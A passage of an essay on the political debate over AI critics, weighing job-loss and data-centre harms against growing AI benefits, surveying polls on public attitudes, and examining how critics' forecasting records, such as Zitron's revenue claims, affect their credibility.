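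Some people accused of the contradiction haven't made it. Kagan-Kans quotes Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who write that AI "is not going to replace your job" but will make it much worse. That may turn out to be false, but it is consistent, because they deny that AI will take the job. Doctorow expects employers to make the mistake of firing people and installing bad AI, then to lose the AI as well when the bubble bursts. Other apparent contradictions come from combining claims made by different people or about different years. Someone can think that AI can't replace an accountant in 2026 and fear that it will in 2030.

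Piper found a better example in Zitron's work. Zitron argues that companies are building far too many data centres to make their money back, and also that many of the planned data centres aren't being built. Both may be true, but he treats them as separate problems for the industry, when delays would save the companies from some of the losses he predicts.

### When the benefits grow

Even a critic who has never made a false prediction has to weigh AI's harms against its benefits. Suppose the noise from a data centre does 10 units of harm to its neighbours, and the AI it runs provides 4 units of benefit to everyone else. The net effect is 6 units of harm. If better models raise the benefit to 40, the net effect is 30 units of benefit, although the noise is the same. Anyone who had objected only that AI wasn't worth the noise would then have to give up the objection.

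But the comparison assumes the noise is necessary. If the company could silence the plant for 2, people would be 38 better off instead of 30. Better models strengthen the case for building the data centre, but not for leaving out the silencers. The same applies to underpaying data workers, and to any other harm that a company could prevent for less than it costs the people harmed.

Job losses are different because the harm can grow as AI becomes more capable. If a worker earns 100 and AI can do the same work for 10, the employer saves 90 by replacing the worker. How much the worker loses depends on what other work is available.

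| Pay in the worker's next job | The worker loses | The employer saves | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 90 | 70 better off |
| 30 | 70 | 90 | 20 better off |
| No job | 100 | 90 | 10 worse off |

When AI can do only one kind of job, most people who lose that job can move to a similar one, as in the first row. As AI learns to do other jobs, more people end up in the lower rows, and the large gain in this example becomes a small loss. Cheaper AI hardly helps, because the employer can never save more than the 100 it used to pay.

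The example leaves out two things that could reverse this. AI might produce more than the worker did, or something no worker could, such as a new drug. If that were worth another 50, people would be 40 better off overall, even in the last row. The worker might also value the free time. So the growing-benefits argument can answer the objection about jobs, but only if the new benefits grow faster than the chance of finding other work shrinks. Greater capability affects both, and no one can tell from a high test score which will change faster.

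The totals also don't show who gains. In the first row, the employer could pay the worker the missing 20 and still be 70 ahead, but nothing forces the employer to. And 90 may do less good in a shareholder's account than in wages.

A claim of right doesn't depend on how much other people gain. Suppose a company violates a person's rights by doing something without her consent that costs her 10. Her complaint is the same whether strangers gain 40 or 4,000. If she would have accepted 12 to allow it, the company could have paid her and still left everyone else 28 better off in the first case. A larger benefit makes it easier to pay people what they are owed, and so harder to excuse not paying them. Few people think such rights are absolute, and most would let the company go ahead without her consent if thousands of lives depended on it. But its defenders would then have to show that they do,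 which is much harder than showing that the models have improved.

Defenders can count only the benefits that AI produces. Piper pays $100 a month for Claude, which has reproduced academic papers for her and tracked down missing books for a school library, and she says it is worth well over that. One of her readers objected that the companies had promised to cure cancer and end death, and that $100 of value meant little if AI did society more harm than good. The reader has a point about the promises. Still, the benefits are far larger than they were in 2024, and critics who weighed them against the harms then should do so again.

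### Believing the sales pitch

Kagan-Kans thinks critics should take the companies' technology more seriously. Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, worries about the opposite mistake. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* explains his term "criti-hype" as criticism that accepts a technology's advertised powers and then warns about them. Such critics give the company free advertising, because a product that could ruin the world must be very powerful.

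In 2024 Vinsel extended the complaint to what researchers choose to study. The National Education Policy Center's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises his argument that academics who publicly denounce harm often then study the latest hyped technology, which few people use yet, instead of what is hurting people now.

His warning applies to anyone who quotes an executive's prediction as proof that jobs are about to disappear. A union that used Suleyman's February forecast about lawyers and accountants to frighten its members into action would have repeated a claim that he softened four months later.

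Vinsel's point about choosing topics fits AI less well than it did. More than half of Americans now use a chatbot at least once a week, according to Piper, so chatbots are no longer a technology that few people have used. The point still applies to superintelligence, but a critic who waits until people are in pain may be too late to prevent it.

Blix and Glimmer accept that AI companies exaggerate, but they point out that the sales pitch is aimed at investors and employers, while workers hear it as a threat. Proving that the claim is exaggerated therefore helps investors more than workers. They think critics should ask what a company's exaggerations reveal about its plans.

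Critics can avoid both mistakes by taking their facts about capability from independent testers and stating any further claims about capability as conditions. A critic can ask, "If Anthropic builds what it says it is building, who will pay the accountants?" without assuming that Anthropic will succeed. Lovely argues against Amodei in roughly this way.

### What the public objects to

Brian Merchant answered Kagan-Kans in *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate* (2026). He pointed to polls in which more Americans are worried than enthusiastic about AI, successful campaigns against data centres, majority support for AI laws in several states, and the popularity of the actors' and writers' strikes. He argued that much of this came from objections the left had made first, about labour, energy and the use of artists' work without consent. He gave some credit to AI executives, who keep saying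 they will automate the world's jobs. The November votes on data centres have since strengthened his case.

None of Merchant's examples depends on AI being useless, and he doesn't think it is. On a Carnegie Endowment podcast, he said there was little dispute that AI can write code.

Later polls support his view of the public mood. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys that ask about AI in different ways and found more negative than positive views in all of them. In one, by the Pew Research Center, 52% of respondents were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited than concerned. Most of the remaining respondents chose a middle option, so the size of the gap depends on the question's wording.

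It is harder to tell whether people hold these views because they think AI doesn't work. If they did, opposition should have fallen in 2026, when the models improved enormously. Opposition grew instead, and people reported worries that they would not have if they thought AI was fake. *Americans' Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) reports that Americans became more worried about AI moving too fast, and that young adults drove a rise in concern about its effects on the environment and education. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Scripps News, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which 64% said AI was developing too fast. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) adds that eight in ten wanted the government to make it a priority to protect workers and keep AI under human control.

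*Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, describes the best direct test, an experiment by Simon Friis and James Riley. They asked 2,357 American adults about a sample of 940 occupations. Each person first said whether they would support using today's AI in an occupation, and then whether they would support it if AI could do the job better and more cheaply than people. Support for automation rose from 30% of occupations to 58%.

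The objection to automating the work of data-entry clerks and transport planners was mostly about performance, so critics who share it should expect to lose support as AI improves. But people rejected AI as clergy, childcare workers and therapists however good it was, because they thought using it in those jobs was wrong in itself. Friis and Riley found only a small group of such occupations. Yet 42% of occupations still lacked support for automation even when AI was better and cheaper, so in many jobs people must have been unwilling to replace workers even though they didn't think it absolutely forbidden.

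The finding that people accept automation when AI is good enough seems to conflict with the polls, which show people turning against AI in the year it improved so much. Part of the explanation may be that Friis and Riley asked about one job at a time. Someone can be happy for AI to replace data-entry clerks, dental receptionists and tax advisers, and still be alarmed by a company that wants to replace all of them at once. The experiment also left out two things that accompany improvements in AI in the real world: new data centres near people's homes and the question of who would keep the savings.

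People also fear more job losses than the evidence supports. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) found that the average American worker saw a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years, whether or not they used it at work. If they were right, one worker in five would lose a job by the end of 2027. But Hartley and colleagues found no significant effect on job postings or layoffs in the occupations most exposed to AI. If that continues, some of the opposition could fade because AI changed less than people feared, whereas critics are usually told they will lose ground because AI improves.

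Bracy agrees with Merchant that the left has public opinion on its side, but thinks much of this comes from how badly the AI industry behaves and how its billionaires talk. Bracy mostly sides with Kagan-Kans on strategy, despite thinking that it doesn't matter politically whether AGI is close. An organiser who has told people that AI is unimportant can't then ask them to make it the centre of their politics. Merchant's evidence is also mostly about popularity, which doesn't prove that an objection is sound.

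In *The left need sharper AI politics*, a New York Times columnist thinks the chance that AI won't reshape the economy shrinks with every new model. The writer Freddie deBoer had responded to an earlier column by saying that a real change won't need anyone to shout about it. The columnist answered that the change might come suddenly rather than gradually, so people should think about it in advance.

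### How much a bad record matters

When a critic has been wrong about AI's progress, people have good reason to trust that critic's next forecast less. How much they should discount the critic's other claims depends on whether they can check those claims independently. For example, readers can check Zitron's claims about electricity themselves, but they have much less evidence for judging his claims about fraud.

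Zitron's case has changed. According to Piper, he argued in 2024 that companies weren't using AI and that it earned too little, and he quoted businesses that said so. By 2026 businesses were paying for it, and he increasingly alleged that the revenue figures were false. He suggested that OpenAI counted free use as sales, but admitted that he had no proof. He also asked how Anthropic could have gone from $700 million a month in December 2025 to as much as $2.5 billion by April. Anthropic's later prospectus reported $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, or about $2.7 billion a month. Luu adds that Zitron's spreadsheet estimating Anthropic's 2025 revenue left out some days and counted others twice, and that the numbers made sense once someone corrected the errors.

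Errors like these are a strong reason not to rely on Zitron about the companies' finances. They don't affect whether Kenyan labellers were underpaid or whether xAI needed a permit, and those objections would be equally valid if he had made them. But most people don't separate claims this carefully. A legislator who hears that a well-known critic was wrong about everything may stop listening to other critics, including residents of a town who only want quieter turbines.

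Confidence makes this problem worse. Luu quotes the security researcher Michał Zalewski, who thinks writers win large audiences by leaving no room for doubt, and then find it hard to change their minds because the opinion has become their brand. Confident optimists about technology are rewarded too. In 2001 the futurist Ray Kurzweil expected unlimited lifespans by 2011, and admirers still cite his accuracy. A member of Congress can check the permits in Southaven directly, but has to rely on someone else's forecast of what AI will do to jobs in 2028. Zitron's record will make his forecasts less credible, and so will Suleyman's if lawyers and accountants are still doing most of their own work in August 2027, when the 18 months in his prediction end.
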